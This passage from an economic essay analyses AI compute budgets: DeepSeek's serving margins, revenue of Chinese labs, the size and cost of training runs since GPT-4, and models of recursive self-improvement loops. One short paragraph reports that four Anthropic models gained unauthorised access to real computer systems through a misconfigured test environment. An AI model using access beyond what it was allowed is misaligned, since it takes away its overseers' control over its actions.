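| Chip rental | 43,536 chip-hours | $2 per hour | $87,072 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Subtracting the rent leaves $474,955, which is 545 per cent of the rent and 85 per cent of income, the usual measure of gross margin. Anthropic reached the same margin in the first half of 2026, but on money that customers actually paid.

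DeepSeek said its real revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical income because V3 cost customers much less than R1, people using the website and app paid nothing, and it cut its prices automatically at night. It did not publish the real figure. It had to collect at least 15.5 per cent of the theoretical income to cover the rent.

Even if DeepSeek had earned its full theoretical income, the roughly $173 million a year left after rent would not have been profit, because DeepSeek also had to pay for staff, experiments and training. Z.ai, a smaller Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 alone.

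The calculation is better evidence that DeepSeek could serve its models cheaply. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team nearly matched DeepSeek's reported speed on 96 rented chips, at a cost of about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for output. Sharing machines with researchers contributed little to the margin. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 machines for customers all day, the day's rent would have been $106,752 and the markup would have been 426 per cent.

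### Moving a machine from one job to the other

A machine that changes jobs has to clear one model from its chips and load another. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group built partly to shorten this step. Starting a large model from scratch on eight chips took more than four minutes. When the engineers kept the model's parameters in the machine's ordinary memory, they could clear it from the chips in about one second and reload it in about four seconds.

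The speed matters because customers come back without warning. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to rarely used models on 1,100 chips. When chips could return to serving customers in five seconds, other work could borrow about 38 per cent of their time, but when the return took four minutes, it could borrow less than 8 per cent. The 38 per cent is an upper limit, since the replay assumed that other work was always waiting and any idle chip could do it. DeepSeek has an easier problem because demand for a popular model falls at a predictable hour, and a four-minute start once a night wastes almost no chip time.

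A training job must also be able to recover when it loses its machines, so it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to resume. A job that saves every hour loses half an hour of work on average if the interruption is sudden, and almost none if it has time to save first. The job must also be able to continue on fewer chips without changing the resulting model.

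*EasyScale* (2022) describes a system built for such jobs and reports results from a working cluster of more than 3,000 chips, where customers had priority. On one day in late 2021, training jobs used an average of 459 chips that would otherwise have been idle. The jobs released chips within seconds and started using free ones again within five minutes. The system interrupted them 362 times that day, and no job failed.

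Reinforcement learning, a newer training method, suits borrowed chips even better. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. These attempts are a form of inference, so chips that serve customers can run them. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the attempts took over 70 per cent of training time in their tests. By running some of them on chips that were also serving customers, they trained 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems limited to their own chips, while still meeting response-time targets for customers. They used at most 48 training chips and 64 serving chips, so their results may not apply to a frontier developer's clusters.

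Discounts address the same problem by shifting demand to quieter hours. At R1's prices, DeepSeek's theoretical income was more than six times its rent, so it could halve the price at night and still earn three times the rent. If enough customers moved to the night to level demand, 227 machines could do the work of 278, leaving 51 for researchers around the clock. That is much better for a long training run than having more machines at night and none by day. Batch discounts go further, because customers agree to wait minutes or hours and the developer can run their requests whenever machines are free. But discounted requests use the same idle hours as research, so a developer with many experiments waiting has less reason to offer discounts.

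### A tenth of the revenue

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The annualised figures below come from 张's account of the report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
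| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| **All six** | **$11 billion** |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion |

DeepSeek's revenue figure is the least certain. The research firm Rhodium Group puts it at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

Chinese developers have many users, but few of them pay, and those who do pay less than Americans. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's has about 130 million. Z.ai's chatbot subscription costs 79 yuan, or about $12, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that text models and general assistants earn little within China, so developers increasingly depend on customers abroad.

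Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish detailed accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took these figures from their prospectuses.

| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| **Revenue per compute dollar** | **$0.29** | **$0.14** |

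R&D took 79 per cent of MiniMax's compute spending and 95 per cent of Z.ai's. Z.ai could spend so little on inference because it mostly installed models on its customers' own machines. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) puts these installations at 85 per cent of revenue, with a margin of 59 per cent. The ratio in the title is about right for Z.ai, but by Epoch AI's figures MiniMax's operating loss was only about $5 for each dollar of revenue. The higher figure for MiniMax probably includes paper losses of the kind that inflated Anthropic's net loss.

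Z.ai has since shifted from installation work, which needed too many staff to grow quickly, towards selling access through its API. Installation work fell to 13.5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Gross margins in the first half of the year were only about 26 per cent at Z.ai and 18 per cent at MiniMax, according to Rhodium estimates in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). By the self-financing condition, Z.ai would have to use 74 per cent of its compute for paying customers just to keep its total compute constant, and MiniMax 82 per cent.

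DeepSeek has better margins, but its revenue also doesn't cover its compute costs. Epoch AI estimates a margin of 70 to 80 per cent on API sales of its V4 models, while Rhodium estimates 45 per cent for the whole company, perhaps because the company-wide figure includes free users. DeepSeek uses over 70 per cent of its compute for training. With less than 30 per cent left for serving its models and a margin of 45 per cent, it earns at most about 55 cents in revenue for each dollar it spends on compute.

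### How they keep up

Despite this, Chinese models are only months behind the best. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest downloadable model, six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests.

ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for training out of their other businesses, as Google and Meta do. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the year to March 2026, mostly for cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank. These companies also earn money from models that the revenue table leaves out. In the first quarter of 2026, producers in China released about 128,000 very short video dramas, more than 95 per cent of them made with AI. 张 reports that such producers have spent up to 120 million yuan a day on advertising with ByteDance. At that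 rate, they would spend more than $6 billion a year, well above ByteDance's figure in the table. However, 120 million was a peak, and some producers would have advertised even without AI.

But this source is shrinking. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Caixin Global (2026) cites a forecast by the credit-rating company Moody's that China's leading technology companies will invest $140 billion to $165 billion in 2026, compared with more than $785 billion for the six largest American ones.

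The start-ups rely on investors. DeepSeek began with money from High-Flyer, its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It is now partly state-owned and is preparing to list in Shanghai, with a reported valuation of $74 billion. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar companies raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 sum is roughly six times the annualised revenue of the four named companies. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. These developers use outside capital much as OpenAI does, but they raise smaller sums and have lower margins.

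Followers can spend less partly because they have less to find out. DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, and a developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. If the final run takes only a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute, as Denain and Wu estimate, a developer that already knew what worked could in principle produce a similar model for a tenth to a quarter of the cost. Some Chinese developers face a spending gap of about that size. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). No follower saves the full amount, because published papers leave out a great deal and a distilled model still needs research of its own. Copying also works only while other developers fund the original research.

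Sparse models like DeepSeek's lower the cost of both training and serving. Releasing the models for download also helps, because other companies then supply the chips to run them. According to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*, outside companies handled about 70 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's use on OpenRouter on 16 September 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers choose among models and the companies that host them. DeepSeek can therefore use more of its own chips for training, but it gives up most of the revenue.

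American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, however much money they raise. Chinese chipmakers are beginning to supply alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese hardware.

### What cheap, downloadable models do to margins

A developer that releases a model for download is usually the first company to lose money from it. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released it for download the same day. Within a day 12 other companies were offering the model, and by 15 September 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai's. Total use of the model grew by 17 per cent in those 20 days, but Z.ai's share of that use fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

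A host has no research to pay for, so it can make money at any price above the cost of serving. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards that cost and the gross margin, *m*, towards zero. At a margin of zero, the largest possible growth factor, *s* / (1 − *m*), equals *s*, the share of compute that serves paying customers. A developer that also does research has an *s* below one, so at that margin it cannot maintain its compute out of revenue.

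Moonshot has been seeking up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026 under a licence that required large hosting companies to sign a commercial agreement. Because Moonshot would have no serving costs, a 30 per cent share would be worth as much as serving the same customers itself at a 30 per cent margin. Z.ai's margin on its API was 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026. Moonshot's licence may be hard to enforce, because nobody knows whether copyright protects a model's parameters. It also exempts companies that use the model only internally. Z.ai has agreed to share revenue with Amazon.

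American developers also face this competition, though less directly. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports estimates cited by Rhodium that a typical task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with a Chinese model, $1 to $2 with a leading GPT model and $2 to $4 with Claude. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warns that if cheap models do most of what businesses need, American companies may struggle to justify their prices and the investment behind them.

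Customers have so far moved a larger share of their usage than of their spending to Chinese models. These models process 46.4 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Anthropic processes 14.8 per cent but receives more than half of all spending there. Its customers therefore pay at least five times as much per token as other developers' customers on the platform. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch models. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, only 5.8 per cent of businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used such platforms, though some others will have used Chinese models through the large cloud companies.

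The pressure is greatest on models that are no longer the best. GPT-5 would have needed ten or eleven months to earn back its research cost, which is longer than a lead of six or seven months. Anthropic could recover a similar cost in about four months because its margin is higher. It has some room to cut prices, but less than its margin suggests. If it had halved prices in the first half of 2026 without selling any more, its revenue per dollar spent on compute would have fallen from $1.82 to 91 cents.

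Chinese developers can keep up this pressure only while investors pay for it. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, says they will depend heavily on a favourable stock market, which has historically been a risky bet in China. If the money ran out, they would release fewer new models, and American developers could keep their lead for longer. But any company with enough chips could still sell access to the models already released for little more than the cost of running them.

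## What the compute budget buys: training runs since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. But the final training run for GPT-5, its main new model of 2025, was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, the model before it. Investors and customers had paid for the chips, and OpenAI was using most of them for work other than a single very large training run.

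### The largest known runs

Developers rarely publish the size of a training run. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and what share of their peak speed they achieved. Every figure in the table is an estimate.

| Model | Released | Operations | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about $50 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | – |
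| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1 to 6 × 10²⁶ | $170 million to $800 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | about 10²⁷ | about $900 million |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 0.8 to 1 × 10²⁷ | $500 million to $1 billion |

Grok 4 is the best-documented training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100 chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train it. Epoch calculated the cost from chip rental rates, and again from depreciation on purchased chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. But both calculations use the same chip-hour figure, which is based on vague public statements by xAI. Completing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that many chip-hours would also require the chips to average 56 per cent of their peak speed, which is unusually high.

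GPT-4's cost is inferred from Poleg's finding, in *The price of the frontier*, that the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did. The Mythos estimate comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. It assumes 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak. The cost in the table is based on a price of $2 an hour per H100.

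Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts GPT-6's training run at 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips, at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The chips are a newer type, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The estimates of total operations for GPT-6 and GPT-4.5 assume that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as the Mythos estimate does.

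These counts are not perfectly comparable, because the Mythos figure is for 8-bit operations, while those for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 assume 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers are less precise, but an H100 processes them twice as fast. In 16-bit terms, the assumed Mythos run would come to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat fewer than GPT-6's.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used 25 times as many operations, which puts it at the lower end of that range. GPT-6 falls below the range. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-4 would have meant a run of roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, but GPT-6's run was probably nearer 10²⁷, which is growth of about three times a year. Even if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, which would double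 the estimate for GPT-6, growth since GPT-4 would be just under four times a year.

Part of the apparent slowdown may be due to limited public information. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. Google and Anthropic may have finished larger runs without outsiders knowing. OpenAI, however, has confirmed that GPT-6 was its largest run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

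The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the cost of current training runs at about $500 million and the cost of next-generation runs at $1 billion to $10 billion. GPT-6's run is at or just below $1 billion, the bottom of the next-generation range. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that 400,000 chips would come online for what comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A run using all 400,000 chips for as long as GPT-6's run, at the same price per chip, would cost $2 billion to $4 billion.

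More money has meant larger runs, but the runs have grown much more slowly than the budgets. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, and GPT-4.5's final run took between 3 and 12 per cent of it. In 2026 OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion, and GPT-6's run took 1 or 2 per cent of that.

The cost of a training run understates the money needed to start one. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis cost $35.8 billion and holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At that rate, a site with GPT-6's 100,000 chips would cost about $8 billion, roughly ten times as much as the run. Somebody has to finance the whole site, although it is free for other work once the run ends after three or four months.

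### Where the rest of the compute goes

The most detailed public estimate of how a frontier developer divides its compute is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, other research and unreleased models | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Epoch AI took the totals from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the totals include a forecast for the last three months of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full cost of research compute at $2 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the full cost would be $4 billion,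 and the final runs' share would be even smaller.

Final training runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of R&D spending. Engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy, whereas experiments crash, wait in queues and need debugging. If experiments are half as efficient, a final run that takes 10 per cent of R&D spending performs about 18 per cent of the operations.

If Chinese developers can skip experiments by copying the leaders, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. Denain and Wu find mixed evidence for this. Final runs took 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, more than twice OpenAI's share, but only 12 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if a family of video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, is excluded.

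As OpenAI gained customers, it used more of its compute to serve them. R&D took almost three-quarters of the compute budget in 2024 but about half in 2025. R&D spending still rose, to around $8 billion, because the total budget grew to $16.3 billion.

Anthropic kept a larger share for research. At least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, or about $5.9 billion, went on training, research and its own use of Claude. That would have paid for six to twelve runs at GPT-6's estimated cost. Anthropic doesn't say how much went on final training runs, and outsiders can't subtract the internal use, which includes Claude writing code for Anthropic's engineers.

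### Why GPT-5 took a smaller run

Until late 2024, developers spent nearly all of a model's training compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training, which then taught the model to follow instructions and solve problems, typically took about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers found a much better way to use post-training, by having models practise long chains of reasoning on problems whose answers a computer could check.

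Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, an equally good model would need the same $2 million of post-training but only $20 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies between tests.

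The new post-training methods explain how GPT-5 could be better than GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied them to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Larger models are slower to experiment on, and good practice problems take months to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a new model, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

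GPT-4.5 had also shown the risks of a very large run. OpenAI probably meant it to be GPT-5, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" for OpenAI. It was also expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. The lower cost of serving a smaller model may have been another reason for OpenAI's choice, though Epoch AI is unsure how much it mattered.

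Earlier GPT models each used around 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke that pattern, but it was less unusual among the best models of its time. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger than most of its competitors but not clearly better.

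In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship model would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep improving models with so little extra compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training, it matches pre-training in eight months at that rate. Each further tenfold increase then takes more compute than all the earlier training combined.

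The prediction about GPT-6 was right. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model combines large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (work to make it behave as its users intend). OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, far less than it did for GPT-4.5. A larger training run doesn't have to make the product more expensive, although a price reveals little about what a model costs to serve.

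In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on several tests of professional work and programming but scores 61.2 to Fable's 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The largest training run in OpenAI's history therefore did not give OpenAI a clear lead. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large Fable's run was, so it may not have been smaller than GPT-6's.

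### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the new post-training, makes the size of a training run harder to define. Because the model's practice attempts are a form of inference, much of a run is now the same computation as answering customers, though it earns no revenue.

Reinforcement learning gets fewer operations than pre-training for the same money, because inference keeps chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 per cent. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. That is about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training at 25 per cent of peak, but only 1.8 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. A developer that moved $100 million from pre-training to reinforcement learning would appear to have shrunk its training run, even though it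 had spent the same amount and perhaps got a better model.

Some of the compute behind a model falls outside its final training run. Epoch AI asks whether, when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model should count towards the small one. If it should, the total for a model with a modest final run may include the compute for a very large earlier model that the developer never released.

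AI models also do more of the research. OpenAI told Axios that GPT-6 was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Anthropic's internal use of Claude is research compute of the same kind, and at customer prices it would cost more than the company's payroll. When a model designs experiments, writes the code and checks the results, the developer pays for chips instead of researchers' time. The research budget can then double without any training run getting larger.

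The largest run alone may be a poor measure of the loop, because a developer may get more from a thousand small experiments that improve its methods than from one run ten times the size. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expects Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The owner of such a site can use this capacity for one large run or divide it among experiments that test hundreds of ideas.

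However, outsiders can't tell from a budget whether those experiments were worthwhile. If a company reports that it spent $6 billion on research, the money may have gone on discoveries, on failed ideas or on staff who used AI freely because they weren't charged for it. A final run at least produces a model that customers can compare with its rivals.

### Chips, power and time

Some runs have been limited by things a developer could not simply buy, such as enough chips in one place. GPT-6's 100,000 chips equal about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but that power was spread over many sites. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4.5. In a discussion quoted by Lockwood, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train the model across several. Training across sites is harder because the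 chips have to keep exchanging results over slower connections.

Tootoonchian said the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance, the ability to keep going when hardware fails. If each chip ran for five years on average before failing, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. With 400,000 chips, the interval would be less than seven minutes. One failure can stop the whole run until the system restores its last checkpoint.

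New hardware can also take a long time to work properly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that difficulties with Nvidia's new systems had made it harder to finish very large models on time.

Getting power has also caused delays. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, while Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests. At Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI later trained GPT-6, its partner Crusoe decided to build a power plant. The most efficient gas turbines also had waits of up to seven years, so Crusoe avoided the wait by buying 29 less efficient turbines based on jet engines.

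Chips became scarcer in 2026. By May the price of renting one had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chips are even scarcer for Chinese developers because of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

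A developer short of chips can run the ones it has for longer, but this stops being worthwhile after a while. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it a longer run, of *T* years, but commits it to older methods and chips. If these improve by a factor of *g* a year, the value of the finished run is proportional to

*T* × *g*^(−*T*)

which is highest when *T* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and the performance of chips for their price by 1.35 times, so *g* is about 4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The calculation assumes that a developer cannot adopt better methods once the run has started. With the uncertainty in both rates, the answer could be anywhere between 6 and 14 months.

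Runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which would bring them to this limit in 2027. GPT-6's run lasted 90 to 120 days, well short of the limit and no longer than GPT-4.5's run of 90 to 165 days. OpenAI may have preferred to finish sooner because a model stays in the lead for only a few months.

Shorter runs could explain part of the slowdown since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. If runs also got 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow 4.6 times a year, in line with the historical trend. Without longer runs, it would grow only 3.3 times a year, and GPT-6 did not use every chip that a record-size site could hold.

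### Delays by choice

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft, according to The Indian Express (2026). Anyone who copied the model's parameters could run it without Anthropic's safeguards and without paying to train it. Anthropic had the money and apparently the chips, so this is the clearest known case of a developer postponing a run it could have started.

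The delay probably wasted little compute, because researchers or customers could use the chips in the meantime. But Anthropic lost time when it could have been selling the model, and a month matters because most of its revenue comes from model versions less than six months old. The company warned investors that stronger safeguards could delay new models and weaken its competitive position.

Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after four of its models gained access to real computer systems without permission. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic blamed the set-up and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight.

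OpenAI's best-known delay came after training, when it slowed the release of GPT-6 for more safety testing. It had judged that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had already paid for the training run, so the delay held back revenue rather than spending. Brockman told Stratechery that a great deal of the compute for GPT-6 went into safety and alignment, but he gave no figure.

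These decisions were voluntary, and a company that fears losing customers has a reason to keep such delays short. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would let governments block risky training at frontier developers. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. A 90-day wait would be as long as the low estimate for GPT-6's entire training run.

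Under such a law, a developer could have the revenue, chips and power for a larger run and still not be allowed to start it. It would still owe its suppliers for the compute. It could raise some of that money by serving more customers, or by renting chips to a competitor whose run the government had not also stopped.

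## Formal models of the loop and its limits

Since GPT-4, the largest known training runs have grown about threefold a year, and their budgets have grown faster. Whether the next billion dollars of revenue will do more for a developer than the last billion did depends on how strongly each link in the loop responds to the one before it. Past growth can't show whether it will, and economists have tried to model those responses mathematically.

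### When a loop speeds up

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI progress as a network of links, each with its own elasticity. In this model, the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

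Suppose that 1 per cent more compute makes a company's models 0.5 per cent more capable, that 1 per cent more capability brings in 1.5 per cent more revenue, and that 1 per cent more revenue buys 1 per cent more new compute. The strength of this revenue loop is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1, or 0.75. If the company has 100 units of compute and buys 50 a year, its compute is growing by 50 per cent a year. By the time it has 200 units, its yearly purchases have risen by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68. The table compares this with two stronger loops.

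| Strength of the loop | Yearly purchases at 100 units | Yearly purchases at 200 units | Growth rate at 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50 | 84 | 42% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 50 | 115 | 57% |

The company keeps growing in all three cases, but its growth speeds up as it gets larger only if the loop strength is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in any input from outside the loop. Whether the company can finance itself is a separate question. A company with a loop strength of 0.75 may pay for all its compute out of revenue, while one with a strength of 1.2 may need investors at every step.

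Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on a loop that runs through research. Better training methods produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find still better methods. Their condition for acceleration is

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

where *r* is the improvement in methods from 1 per cent more research effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty of new discoveries, *e* is the response of research effort to capability, and *k* is the response of capability to better methods. They set *r* at 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

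They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their value of 6.5 for *k* means a model gains one point on the index when methods improve by about 15 per cent. For the loop to keep its pace, a one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by 15 per cent, enough to find the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues' best evidence is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The researchers think the engineers very likely overstated the gain, but that the benefit per point is rising. They conclude that AI progress has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration but might do so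 soon.

#### Adding revenue to the calculation

The comparison of 9 per cent with 15 per cent leaves out the revenue loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to work more slowly and leave estimating them for later. They do give a condition that includes such loops, using a general method from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' (2026) work on networks of innovation.

This approach matters because two weak loops can accelerate growth together. Suppose a 1 per cent larger stock of compute raises purchases of compute by 0.6 per cent and the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in methods raises discovery by 0.6 per cent and purchases by 0.5 per cent. Either loop would fade on its own, but if compute and methods both grow by 1 per cent, purchases and discoveries each rise by 1.1 per cent and growth speeds up. Davidson and colleagues express this as a matrix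 of responses whose largest eigenvalue has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Here it is 1.1.

The published figures allow a rough version of the missing estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that extra training compute raises capability as much as better methods do, so a point on the index also costs about 15 per cent more compute. If research supplies 9 per cent of better methods for each point, revenue has to supply the other 6 per cent in compute. (Their full condition also counts revenue spent on data and experiments, which would lower the bar further.)

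Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 30-fold from the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, roughly the period in which Claude gained those 16 points. That is more than 20 per cent a point. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled every year, a pace that would give about 9 per cent a point. Both figures are above 6, but they are calculated as if better models caused all of the growth, including sales that came from advertising, extra chips to serve customers and business lost by rivals. If better models caused only half of the growth at OpenAI's pace, revenue would supply about 4 per cent a point, and the total of 13 would fall short. The finding that there is no acceleration yet may therefore depend on leaving revenue out, and the available data are too rough to settle whether it does.

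The weakest assumption in the revenue loop is that 1 per cent more revenue always buys 1 per cent more compute. Anthropic paid SpaceX about three times the usual price when it needed chips in a hurry. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that developers' budgets have depended more on investors' expectations than on sales. They suggest measuring how much a better model adds to the whole budget, including the money a company can raise, but nobody has a good estimate of this effect.

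### Automation across the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a much wider loop, in which AI takes over work, the economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Each year the simulated economy divides its output:

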